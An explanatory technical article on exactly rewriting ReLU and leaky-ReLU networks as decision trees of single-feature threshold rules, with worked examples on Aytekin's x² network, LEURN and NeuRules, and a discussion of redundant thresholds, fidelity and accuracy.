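# Rewriting neural networks and decision trees as single-feature threshold rules, and removing redundant thresholds without changing the model

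## Threshold rules and what it means to rewrite a model exactly

Neural networks and decision trees are models that learn from examples to predict something, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, from a list of input values called features. A small decision tree is easy to follow because it consists of comparisons like "age above 40". A neural network consists of long weighted sums, so nobody can see directly how it reaches a decision. For some networks, a program can compute a set of such comparisons that gives the same prediction as the network on every possible input. The resulting rules tend to be long, partly because some comparisons are redundant. For example, a rule that already requires age to be above 40 doesn't need to check whether it is above 30. Removing redundant comparisons shortens the rules without changing any prediction. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward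 Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, dates the first method for extracting rules from neural networks to 1988. Most research in the field has pursued the weaker goal of finding rules that approximate the network.

### Networks and trees

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Leaky ReLU also leaves positive inputs unchanged but multiplies negative ones by a small slope. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) uses a slope of 0.3, so an input of −2 becomes −0.6.

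Both functions consist of two straight pieces that meet at zero, and exact rewriting depends on this. Aytekin observes that on either piece, the activation only multiplies the sum by a fixed slope. So once we know which piece each neuron is on, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A neuron's piece depends on whether its sum is above zero, and the activation pattern records this for every neuron on a given input. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to activations with any finite number of straight pieces. A curved activation must first be replaced by one made of straight pieces, so the result only approximates the original network.

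A decision tree is a branching sequence of tests. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary. An input starts at the root, each internal node applies a test and sends the input down one branch, and the input stops at a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tests from the root to a leaf form a path, and the depth of the tree is the length of its longest path. Every input follows exactly one path, so a tree can be written as a list of rules, one per leaf, each of the form "if these tests have these outcomes, predict this".

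### Boxes and slanted cuts

A univariate threshold rule compares one feature with one number. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg (1994), in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, write it as xᵢ > k. An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of several features with a number:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d + a_{d+1} > 0

An oblique rule with only one nonzero weight is a univariate rule. Other authors call univariate rules "axis-aligned" or "axis-parallel", and oblique rules "multivariate".

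If age runs across a sheet of paper and income runs up it, a univariate test is a vertical or horizontal cut, and several such cuts divide the sheet into rectangles. An oblique test, such as "age plus half of income above 60", is a slanted cut, and several of these leave triangles and irregular polygons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) contrasts the "shards" into which ReLU networks divide the input space with the boxes of a tree. Each piece is a cell, the set of inputs that give the same outcome on every test. With univariate rules, a cell is always a box, fully described by a lower and an upper limit for each feature, some of which may be infinite. The inputs for which an ordinary tree predicts a given class therefore form a finite union of boxes, as *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (2026) puts it. Univariate cuts can only approximate a slanted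 border with a staircase, which is the main difficulty in rewriting ordinary networks as univariate rules.

There are also far fewer univariate cuts than oblique ones. For n training examples with d features, Murthy and colleagues count at most n·d distinct univariate cuts, while the number of distinct oblique cuts can be up to 2^d times the number of ways to pick d of the n examples. With 100 examples and five features, these limits are 500 and about 2.4 billion. Standard tree-learning programs such as CART and C4.5 can try every univariate cut at a node and keep the best, which partly explains why ordinary trees are univariate.

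### Two limits per feature

Suppose every test has the form "feature above t", with outcome yes or no. For each feature, keep two numbers while going down a path: the lower limit l and the upper limit u that the tests so far have established. At the root, l is minus infinity and u is plus infinity. Further down, the input's value lies above l and at or below u. When a new test on that feature arrives, with threshold t, there are three possibilities:

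- If t is at or below l, the value must be above t. The outcome is yes for every input that gets this far, and the threshold is redundant.
- If t is at or above u, the outcome is no for every such input, and the threshold is again redundant.
- If t lies strictly between l and u, the outcome is open. A yes raises l to t, and a no lowers u to t.

*LEURN* (Aytekin, 2023) uses this check to simplify the rules of a network designed to test single features. The example below applies it to a made-up path of four tests for a loan applicant aged 52 with an income of 30 (in thousands).

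| Test | Limits on that feature before the test | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| age above 40 | none | yes | lower limit on age becomes 40 |
| income above 35 | none | no | upper limit on income becomes 35 |
| age above 30 | age above 40 | yes, necessarily | none: 30 is below the lower limit, so the threshold is redundant |
| age above 48 | age above 40 | yes | lower limit on age becomes 48 |

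The applicant's cell is "age above 48, income at most 35". No applicant can reach the "no" branch of the third test. If we delete the test and that branch, and attach whatever follows the "yes" branch to the second test, every applicant still reaches the same leaf as before.

Checking whether a threshold is redundant takes little computation because all thresholds on one feature lie on one number line. The outcomes of all the age tests on a path reduce to a lower and an upper bound on age, and a new age threshold needs one comparison with each, regardless of the path's length or the number of other features. Oblique tests can't be summarized this way. The earlier cuts enclose a many-sided region, and checking a new slanted cut means determining whether it passes through that region. Aytekin gives the difficulty of this task as one reason for wanting a network with univariate rules.

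When two thresholds are equal, the comparisons "at or below" and "at or above" are correct only if all tests use the same strict form. For example, if an earlier test shows that age is *at least* 40, the test "age above 40" is still undecided, because the age could be exactly 40.

The limits also treat every combination of feature values as possible, though some may never occur in real data. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives an example in which only people aged 18 or over have a salary, so "salary above 0" implies "age above 10". The interval check misses this because it tracks each feature separately and no earlier test was on age. It may therefore keep a test that is useless in practice, but it never deletes one that matters.

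### Redundant and superseded thresholds

In the constructed path, a yes to "age above 48" also makes "age above 40" unnecessary for describing the applicant's cell. The threshold of 40 is superseded but not redundant, because its test separates this applicant from a 35-year-old. If that test were removed from the root, the 35-year-old, who now goes to the other half of the tree, would reach the income test and might get a different prediction. A superseded threshold can be dropped from the written rule for a leaf, but its test has to stay in the tree.

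*Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022) removes redundant thresholds in a final step. If an explanation contains both "age ≥ 37" and "age ≥ 48", it drops "age ≥ 37". This works because the conditions are joined by "and". If they were joined by "or", the tighter threshold would be the redundant one. The rule learner in *IMLI* (2020) works on clauses joined by "or", so it drops the larger of two "at least" thresholds on the same feature. The paper proves that the shortened rule is equivalent to the original.

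Siala and colleagues use the term "local redundancy" for any condition that the other conditions in its rule imply, so their counts do not separate redundant from superseded thresholds. They trained trees on public datasets with scikit-learn, a Python library, and found local redundancy in 123 of the 175 classification trees whose analysis finished within an hour. In those trees, it affected about 7% of conditions on average. All 20 of the regression trees (trees that predict a number) whose analysis finished had local redundancy, which affected about 18% of their conditions.

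Nearly all of this must be superseded thresholds. The training settings required at least five examples on each side of every split, whereas a test with a fixed outcome sends every example the same way. A learner that places its tests by looking at data has no occasion to create redundant ones. Rewriting a network is another matter, since the same neurons produce tests on every path, whatever the earlier outcomes were, and many of those tests turn out to be redundant. (A condition can also be unneeded although nothing else in its rule implies it, if dropping it happens to leave the predicted class unchanged. The interval check does not look for that.)

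### Exactness, fidelity and accuracy

An exact rewriting gives the same output as the original model on every possible input. Aytekin describes the tree form of a network as "equivalence and not an approximation". Depending on the purpose, the output may be the model's numerical score or only the class predicted from that score. Reproducing the score is the stronger property. In either case, a rewritten classifier is exactly as accurate as the original because it makes the same predictions, as Lal and Mithal (2022) note of their own rules in *NN2Rules*.

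When a rewriting is not exact, fidelity measures how close it comes. For a model f, a rule set g and N inputs, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, define it as the share of inputs on which the two agree:

fidelity = (number of inputs xᵢ with f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)) / N

Accuracy has the same form, with the true answer yᵢ in place of f(xᵢ). The two measures can differ greatly. As an example, we use four loan applicants, a network, and the one-line rule "predict repayment if income is above 35".

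| Applicant | Income | What happened | Network predicts | Rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | repaid | repaid | repaid |
| B | 30 | repaid | repaid | default |
| C | 25 | default | default | default |
| D | 20 | default | repaid | default |

The network is wrong about D and the rule is wrong about B, so both have an accuracy of 75%. They agree only on A and C, so the fidelity is 50%. The rule predicts repayment as accurately as the network but describes the network poorly, and it doesn't reveal the network's one mistake. With two classes, the model and the rules disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so two predictors with 75% accuracy can disagree on anywhere from none to half of the cases.

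A formula can also have high fidelity to a model but poor accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The usual measure for numerical predictions is R², the share of variation that a formula accounts for, where 1 is perfect. The formula scored 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the real costs. A linear formula fitted directly to the real costs scored 0.78, and the network itself scored 0.87. The first formula failed to copy only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part gave the network its advantage.

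Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of incomes. The linear copy had a fidelity of about 0.65 in that range and among the highest incomes, but only 0.29 among the lowest. Even full agreement on a test set does not prove that a rewriting is exact, because the original and rewritten models may differ on other inputs.

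The word "fidelity" has several meanings. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) avoids it because the literature often uses it to mean agreement with the training data, when what matters is agreement with the network. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses it to mean agreement with a model's internal mechanisms, which requires more than matching outputs.

### Reading the weights or querying the model

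In 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle proposed a classification of rule extraction methods, best known for dividing them by how much of the network they examine. Decompositional methods use the weights to derive rules for each hidden and output neuron, then combine these into rules from inputs to outputs. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its predictions on a set of inputs. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. The usual pedagogical example is TREPAN, which grows a decision tree by querying a network. DeepRED, which works through a deep network layer by layer, is decompositional. *Bern2Edge* (2026) still sorts earlier work this way and classifies TREPAN and DeepRED the same way.

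A purely pedagogical method cannot by itself guarantee an exact rewriting when features can take any value in a range, because no finite number of queries can rule out a disagreement between the queried points. (With a small, finite set of possible inputs, one could query them all.) Decompositional methods can read the weights, which determine where each neuron switches from one straight piece to the next, but this does not guarantee exactness either. According to Lal and Mithal, some earlier decompositional methods replaced the smooth sigmoid activation with a hard on-off switch, which can change predictions. They also report that decompositional rules tend to have higher fidelity and to be harder to understand.

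The field of rule extraction set out to approximate networks, not to reproduce them exactly. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) quotes the definition from Mark Craven's 1996 thesis, in which the goal is a comprehensible description that "closely approximates the network's predictive behavior".

Many methods combine approximate and exact steps, and a single approximate step removes the guarantee that the result matches the original model. Alsowail and colleagues make this clear in their work on breast cancer data. They first trained a decision tree to imitate a network, which is an approximate step, and then wrote out the tree's paths as 14 rules. The rules match the tree exactly, but they approximate the network only as well as the tree does. Their accuracy was 0.89, against 0.94 for the network. Deleting three of the rules raised the accuracy to 0.92,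 which may well be worthwhile for a clinic, but it changed some predictions, whereas deleting a redundant threshold never does.

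## A one-input network that fits y = x²

In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin trained a network to square a number and then wrote it out as a decision tree. The network is small enough that we can follow every branch of the tree by hand and see where the redundant tests come from.

The network takes one number, x, and returns one number through three layers of 2, 2 and 1 neurons. The four neurons in the first two layers use leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.3 for negative sums, the default listed in *LeakyReLU layer*, a documentation page for the Keras neural network library. The last neuron returns its weighted sum unchanged. Aytekin trained the network on 5,000 pairs of x and x², with x evenly spaced from −2.5 to 2.5.

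### How a neuron becomes a threshold on x

Because leaky ReLU only multiplies each neuron's sum by a slope, we can write the network's calculation without it. Let W₀ and W₁ be the weights of the first two layers, σ the activation function, and a₀ the list of slopes (1 or 0.3) that apply in the first layer for a given input. Then the sums in the second layer are

W₁ᵀσ(W₀ᵀx) = (W₁ ⊙ a₀)ᵀW₀ᵀx

where ⊙ means that we multiply each weight leaving a first-layer neuron by that neuron's slope. The activation function has disappeared from the right-hand side. What remains is a product of known numbers, (W₁ ⊙ a₀)ᵀW₀ᵀ, which acts directly on the input. Aytekin calls it the effective weight of the second layer. Each further layer adds one more factor of the same kind.

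The network can be written as a tree because a layer's effective weights depend only on the slopes in earlier layers. Each node tests whether one neuron's sum is positive. After the tests for one layer, the slopes on that path fix the next layer's effective weights, which determine the next tests. At the leaf, the last layer's effective weight gives the output as a linear formula.

The equation leaves out the biases. Aytekin notes that they can be included by appending a constant 1 to the input of each layer. Monke and colleagues see a gap in rigour here, so they specify that the weight matrices carry the 1 from layer to layer and that the activation function must leave it unchanged. With one input, each neuron's sum on a given path then has the form wx + b. The test wx + b > 0 means x > −b/w if w is positive and x < −b/w if w is negative. Every test in the tree is therefore a univariate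 threshold rule, although the network was not designed to produce such rules.

We can see this in numbers by working backwards from the thresholds that Aytekin reports. The two first-layer neurons have positive sums when x is below −1.16 and below 0.32. We can scale these sums to −x − 1.16 and −x + 0.32, because the next layer's weights can absorb any positive factor. One of the second-layer neurons then behaves as if it had weights of −1 and −7 and a bias of −2.07. If s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the first-layer neurons, its sum is

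s₁(x + 1.16) + 7s₂(x − 0.32) − 2.07

When both slopes are 0.3, this comes to 2.4x − 2.39, which is positive for x above 1. When s₁ is 0.3 and s₂ is 1, it comes to 7.3x − 3.96, which is positive for x above 0.54. The same neuron therefore has different thresholds on different branches. (The weights are a reconstruction, but they reproduce all four of this neuron's reported thresholds to within 0.01.)

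### Fifteen tests, of which four matter

Each of the four hidden neurons has two possible outcomes, so the full tree has 2⁴ = 16 leaves and 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 tests. The root tests whether x is below −1.16. On both sides of it, the next test is whether x is below 0.32. The answers to these two tests determine the thresholds of the second-layer neurons:

| x below −1.16? | x below 0.32? | Third test | Fourth test |
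|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | x above 1 | x below −0.1 |
| no | yes | x above 0.54 | x below 0.11 |
| yes | no | x above 0.52 | x below −0.7 |
| yes | yes | x above 0.39 | x below −0.38 |

The third row is impossible, since no number is both below −1.16 and at least 0.32. The interval check from the previous section finds this and the other redundant tests.

Every input below −1.16 is also below 0.32, 0.39 and −0.38, so the second, third and fourth tests are redundant for these inputs. They all reach the same leaf, which can replace the seven tests and eight leaves on this side of the root in the full tree. The neurons behind the deleted tests still affect the output, because their slopes are already multiplied into the leaf's formula.

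For the other inputs, the test "x below 0.32" can go either way. If it fails, x may be on either side of 1, so the third test can also go either way. The fourth test, "x below −0.1", always fails because x is at least 0.32, so two leaves remain in this branch.

If the answer is yes, x lies between −1.16 and 0.32. It can't be above 0.54, so the third test is redundant, but it may be on either side of 0.11, so the fourth test is still needed. This branch also has two leaves left.

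In total, four of the 15 tests are informative, with thresholds at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1. Another six are redundant: inputs do reach them, but always with the same outcome. The last five sit in branches that no input can enter. After removing these 11 tests and the 11 unreachable leaves, Aytekin is left with a tree of four tests and five leaves:

- If x is below −1.16, stop at the first leaf.
- Otherwise, test whether x is below 0.32.
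  - If it is, test whether x is below 0.11. Each answer leads to a leaf.
  - If it isn't, test whether x is above 1. Each answer leads to a leaf.

Aytekin also suggests removing leaves that no training example reaches, if the application can treat inputs that fall there as invalid. This pruning can change the model, because a later input may fall in a removed leaf, and the pruned tree would have no answer for it where the network gives one. It would remove nothing here, since even this network's narrowest region, from 0.11 to 0.32, contains about 210 of the 5,000 training points.

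Building the full tree and then pruning it works for four neurons but quickly becomes impossible as the network grows. Aytekin points out that 64 neurons in the first layer alone would give at least 2⁶⁴ branches. The alternative is to check each branch before creating it, which Montens's master's thesis, *On the number of linear regions in a Rectified Network*, describes as exponentially faster.

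With one input, this amounts to splitting a line into intervals. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that starts with a single interval and splits it layer by layer. In Aytekin's network, the first layer splits the line at −1.16 and 0.32, which leaves three intervals. On each interval, we compute the thresholds of the two second-layer neurons and keep only those that fall inside it. Of the six thresholds, we keep only 0.11 and 1. The procedure never generates the impossible third row of the table.

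### The five linear pieces

Aytekin gives the formula at each of the five leaves:

| Region | Network's output |
|---|---|
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

A simple check that each formula belongs to its region is whether neighbouring formulas agree where their regions meet. They must agree because leaky ReLU has no jumps, so the network's output has none either.

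| Threshold | Formula on the left | Formula on the right | True x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.16 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| 0.11 | −0.23 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The formulas on either side of each threshold agree there to within 0.01, as expected with coefficients rounded to two decimals, so it doesn't matter which region a value exactly on a threshold belongs to. In Aytekin's diagrams, the left branch means that the rule does *not* hold. Someone who assumed the opposite at the test "x above 1" would swap the last two formulas, and the mistake would show up in this check because the output would drop from 0.26 to −1.72 at x = 0.32.

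Aytekin draws two conclusions from the pruned tree. The first is that the network has not learned the symmetry of x², because its thresholds are not symmetric around zero. The formulas also show the asymmetry, giving 0.88 for x = −1 and 0.64 for x = 1 when both should be 1.

The second conclusion is that accuracy suffers below −1.16 and above 1, because the outer regions are unbounded and a straight line can't follow a parabola forever. This is right for inputs far enough out, but accuracy doesn't drop at those two thresholds. Within the training range, the error is never much above 0.4, and the outer lines stay within that margin as far as −2.5 and 2.5. Beyond the training range, the error grows quickly, and at x = 5 the network returns about 14.5 instead of 25. Any network built from finitely many straight pieces eventually fails this way on x².

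The formulas contain other errors that Aytekin doesn't mention. The output is negative between about −0.12 and 0.21, which a square never is, and its lowest point is at 0.11 instead of 0. The slope of x² rises steadily, but the network's slope falls from 2.37 to 0.55 at x = 0.32 before rising again. Since there is only one input, a graph of the output would also show these errors, but the tree gives the exact location of each bend and the exact formula on either side.

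### What the tree costs to store and run

Aytekin also compares the cost of the pruned tree with that of the network:

| | Parameters | Comparisons | Multiplications and additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned tree | 14 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Network | 13 | 4 | 16 |

The tree's 14 parameters are its four thresholds and the two coefficients in each of its five formulas. Without pruning, it would need 15 thresholds and 16 formulas, or 47 parameters. The average of 2.6 comparisons counts each leaf equally. One leaf takes one comparison and the other four take three each. The average over inputs spread evenly across the training range is about 2.5.

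The tree takes less computation than the network but slightly more memory. Once an input reaches its leaf, the tree needs one multiplication and one addition, while the network has to use all its weights and biases. Aytekin claims the computational advantage only for small networks, and notes that the tree has to store a separate set of effective weights for every possible route.

### Joining regions that share a formula

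A tree can sometimes be made smaller even when it has no redundant tests. Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons and computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Both neurons switch at zero, so a tree would test whether x is above zero, and either result is possible. But the network outputs x on both sides, so we could delete the test and merge the two regions. The interval check would miss this because it only checks whether a test's outcome is already fixed and doesn't compare the formulas at the leaves.

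Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, distinguish activation regions, which are sets of inputs with the same activation pattern, from regions defined as the largest on which the output follows one linear formula. For networks with one hidden layer, they show that a neuron's threshold can leave no bend in the output, either because the neuron's outgoing weight is zero or because other neurons that switch at the same place cancel its effect. Neither happens in Aytekin's network. Its five formulas have different slopes, so no regions can be merged.

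### Why one input makes this easy

On any interval where the earlier slopes are fixed, a neuron's sum is a straight line in x and crosses zero at most once, so the neuron adds at most one threshold there. Finding that threshold takes one division. Because each neuron adds so few thresholds, the number of regions stays small. Qi and colleagues prove that for activations with a single bend, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU, the number of regions is at most the product of (width + 1) over the hidden layers. For Aytekin's network, the limit is 3 × 3 = 9. For three hidden layers of ten neurons, it is 1,331, while the full tree would have more than a billion leaves.

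The typical number may be much lower. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) studies one-input ReLU networks with random weights. Each first-layer neuron produces exactly one bend, and in very wide networks each later neuron produces one on average, so the number of regions is roughly the number of hidden neurons plus one. Aytekin's network happens to match this estimate, with four hidden neurons and five regions, although it is neither wide nor random and uses leaky ReLU.

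With many inputs, even counting the regions is hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, so it almost certainly has no efficient solution. The task is manageable if we look only at inputs along a line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, show that for a fixed number of layers, the time needed to find every piece on the line grows only polynomially. Their program often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

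One of their examples is a small network that takes an applicant's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns a loan-approval score and a premium. They follow an applicant whose income rises steadily from $30,000 at age 20 to $50,000 at age 30. The network's formula changes at ages of about 23.3 and 26.7. Age determines income on this path, so each neuron's test is a threshold on age. For applicants in general, the neuron behind the approval score tests whether −1.7 × age + income + 3 is above zero, which is an oblique rule.

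## LEURN, a network that tests one feature at a time

In 2023, Aytekin proposed LEURN ("Learning Explainable Univariate Rules with Neural Networks"), a network that takes several inputs but avoids oblique rules. In every layer, it compares each feature with its own threshold. It uses weighted sums only to set the next layer's thresholds and to produce the output. We can therefore read univariate rules from a trained LEURN network without approximation.

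### What one layer computes

Each layer performs three calculations:

sᵢ = qtanh(BN(x) + τᵢ)

eᵢ = sᵢ · tanh(τᵢ)

τᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢᵀe₀:ᵢ + βᵢ

- x is the input. BN (batch normalisation) puts its features on a common scale by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
- τᵢ contains one number per feature, which sets that feature's threshold in layer i.
- qtanh is a quantised version of tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. It replaces the curve with k flat steps, so sᵢ records only which step each feature lands on.
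- eᵢ is the layer's embedding. It multiplies each answer by tanh(τᵢ), so it depends on both the answer and the threshold.
- e₀:ᵢ is the list of all embeddings so far. The weights Wᵢ and biases βᵢ turn it into the next thresholds.

The first layer has no earlier answers to use, so the network learns its thresholds, τ₀, directly, and they are the same for every input. After the last layer, one more weighted sum of all the embeddings gives the output score. For classification, a final function turns the score into a probability. Because the score is a sum, each test makes a definite contribution to it.

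The steps in qtanh make the thresholds hard. With k = 2, qtanh returns 1 if its input is positive and −1 if it is negative. For feature j, the input is BN(xⱼ) + τⱼ, which is positive when BN(xⱼ) is above −τⱼ. No other feature enters this comparison, because the layer adds τ to x entry by entry. With larger k, each feature has k − 1 thresholds per layer at fixed distances from −τⱼ, so the network can only shift them together.

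These thresholds are in normalised units. If feature j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, the test in original units is

xⱼ > μⱼ − τⱼσⱼ

Batch normalisation often multiplies each feature by a learned scale gⱼ and adds a learned shift bⱼ. The threshold is then μⱼ − (τⱼ + bⱼ)σⱼ/gⱼ, and a negative gⱼ changes the test from "above" to "below". The means and standard deviations must be the fixed values stored after training, because otherwise the threshold would change with every batch of data.

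Flat steps hinder training because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the slope of the error, and a flat step has a slope of zero. LEURN's public code uses the steps to compute the output but the slope of the ordinary tanh to compute the gradient. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* uses a similar method, called a straight-through operator, to train ordinary univariate trees.

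### An example with two features and two layers

Suppose a LEURN network with k = 2 predicts loan repayment from age and income (in thousands). The mean age is 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and the mean income is 40 with a standard deviation of 20. An applicant is 52 and earns 30, which gives normalised values of 1.2 and −0.5. The weights below are made up.

In the first layer, let τ₀ be −0.5 for age and 0.2 for income. The thresholds are 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 45 for age and 40 − 0.2 × 20 = 36 for income. The applicant is above the age threshold and below the income threshold, so s₀ = (1, −1). Since tanh(−0.5) is −0.46 and tanh(0.2) is 0.20, multiplying each by its entry in s₀ gives the embedding e₀ = (−0.46, −0.20).

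Let the next layer's τ for age be twice the age embedding plus the income embedding, and let its τ for income be the negative of their sum. The τ values are then −1.12 and 0.66, which correspond to thresholds of 51.2 for age and 26.8 for income. The applicant is above both thresholds, so s₁ = (1, 1) and e₁ = (−0.81, 0.58).

For the output, let both age embeddings have a weight of −1 and both income embeddings a weight of 1, with no bias:

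| Test | Answer | Embedding | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| age above 45 | yes | −0.46 | +0.46 |
| income above 36 | no | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| age above 51.2 | yes | −0.81 | +0.81 |
| income above 26.8 | yes | 0.58 | +0.58 |

The score is 1.65, which the sigmoid function turns into an 84% probability of repayment. The applicant's cell is "age above 51.2, income above 26.8 and at most 36". A 60-year-old who earns 35 gives the same four answers and gets the same score, because the score depends only on those answers. LEURN's output is constant within each cell, as in an ordinary decision tree, whereas the x² network's output varied linearly within each region.

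Other applicants face different tests in the second layer. A different answer in the first layer reverses the sign of an embedding, which moves both of the thresholds that follow:

| Age above 45? | Income above 36? | Next age threshold | Next income threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 47.3 | 34.7 |
| yes | no | 51.2 | 26.8 |
| no | yes | 28.8 | 53.2 |
| no | no | 32.7 | 45.3 |

This dependence on earlier answers makes the network a tree. It also lets features interact, even though each test uses only one. Here, an applicant's income affects which age threshold comes next.

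Two of the income thresholds in the table are redundant. In the first row, an income above 36 must also be above 34.7, and in the last row, an income of at most 36 can't be above 45.3. The four tests have 16 combinations of answers, but only 12 can occur.

### Why nobody can print the whole tree

With n features and k steps, a layer has kⁿ possible sets of answers, and each set leads to its own thresholds in the next layer. For 14 features and k = 2, there are 16,384 branches after one layer, about 268 million after two and 4.4 trillion after three. Many later branches are impossible, as in the example, but any combination of answers can occur in the first layer because its thresholds are on different features.

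However, each input follows only one path. With 14 features and three layers, this path has 42 tests, which a program can easily list. LEURN therefore explains one input at a time, and its explainer shortens each explanation by removing the redundant thresholds on the path.

A standard tree learner creates a branch only where it has training examples. Most of LEURN's branches have none, but the shared weights still produce thresholds and a prediction for each. Aytekin expects this sharing to help the network generalise to new inputs, but the predictions on those branches have not been directly checked against training examples.

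Because a cell is a box, a program can also generate new inputs that LEURN treats exactly like a given one by picking a random value for each feature between the cell's two limits for that feature. Aytekin proposes using the network as a data generator in this way. For inputs in different cells, the distance between their embeddings measures how similarly the network treats them. A new input's similarity to the nearest training example can then serve as a confidence score.

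### How accurate LEURN was

Aytekin first tested LEURN on Half Moon, an artificial dataset in which two classes form interlocking crescents. Univariate rules can only follow a slanted border in a staircase, so their accuracy may depend on how the crescents are turned. Aytekin rotated the data by 0, 11.25, 22.5 and 45 degrees and trained networks of depth 1 on 10,000 points, averaging ten runs for each value of k:

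| Steps (k) | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.79% | 3.22 |
| 5 | 98.44% | 1.91 |
| 10 | 98.76% | 1.64 |
| 20 | 99.01% | 1.26 |

More steps made LEURN more accurate and less sensitive to rotation. But with 20 steps, a layer can divide two features into 400 boxes instead of four, so much of the gain may come from this finer division. The figures are also slightly optimistic because they use the best validation result from each run. In another test, Aytekin added ten random features to the two real ones, and LEURN with a depth of 3 still classified the validation points perfectly for every value of k.

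The main comparison used 30 public datasets: ten with two classes, ten with several classes and ten where the model predicts a number. The measure is accuracy for the datasets with several classes and, for those with two, AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Model | Two classes (mean AUC) | Several classes (mean accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.860 | 0.763 |
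| SAINT (attention network) | 0.859 | 0.779 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.851 | 0.776 |
| LEURN | 0.850 | 0.769 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.848 | 0.766 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.760 |
| MLP (plain network) | 0.820 | 0.737 |

LEURN beat the plain network on nine of the ten two-class datasets. On the ten numerical tasks, its error was lower than the plain network's on seven but higher than SAINT's on nine.

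Aytekin copied the other models' figures from the paper that introduced SAINT rather than rerunning the models. The LEURN experiments used that paper's code to prepare and split the data, so the comparison is reasonable, but differences of 0.001 or 0.002 are too small to rely on. The tables also don't show how much LEURN's results varied across its 20 training runs per dataset.

Aytekin hoped the comparison would help explain why trees tend to beat networks on tabular data (data in rows and columns). Unlike an ordinary tree, a network's tree has oblique rules and branches that multiply exponentially. LEURN removes only the oblique rules, and on two-class data it closed three quarters of the gap between the plain network and CatBoost. Oblique rules could therefore have been most of the problem, although SAINT closed nearly all of the gap without restricting itself to univariate rules, and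 LEURN also differs from the plain network in other ways, such as passing every earlier embedding to every later layer.

Aytekin later simplified the design. According to Deepcause's *Official Repository for LEURN*, the code now always uses a binarised tanh, which has only two steps, "with no degradation in performance". The repository gives no figures for this. This setting is k = 1 in the repository but k = 2 under the original paper's definition, which counts steps. The paper itself may be inconsistent. Its search for the best settings on the 30 datasets included k = 1, and a single step would leave no threshold, so k probably counts thresholds there.

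### NeuRules

LEURN's results date from 2023, and the figures for competing methods are older. Later networks have learned single-feature conditions in forms that people can print in full. In *Neural Rule Lists*, Xu, Walter and Vreeken (2025) introduced NeuRules, which learns an ordered list of rules. The first rule that fits an input determines the prediction, and inputs that fit none get a default prediction. One rule in a list for heart disease predicts "no" if resting blood pressure is below 151, a heart-trace measure called ST depression is below 2.65 and a test for thalassemia is normal.

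Each condition gives a feature a lower limit a and an upper limit b. During training, NeuRules replaces the hard condition a < x < b with

1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t))

where t is called the temperature. At a low temperature, the formula is close to 1 between the limits and close to 0 outside them. At a higher one, it changes gradually, so gradient descent can move the limits. Suppose they are 0.3 and 0.7. At t = 0.2, a value of 0.5 scores 0.58 and a value of 0.75, just outside, scores 0.42. At t = 0.05, the scores are 0.96 and 0.27. NeuRules lowers t from 0.2 to 0.05 over the second half of training, then fixes the limits and makes the conditions hard.

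LEURN uses hard thresholds whenever it computes an output, so its tree and network are the same function. NeuRules trains a soft model, and making it hard in this last step can change its predictions for inputs near a limit. This matters little in practice because the hard list replaces the network as the model people use.

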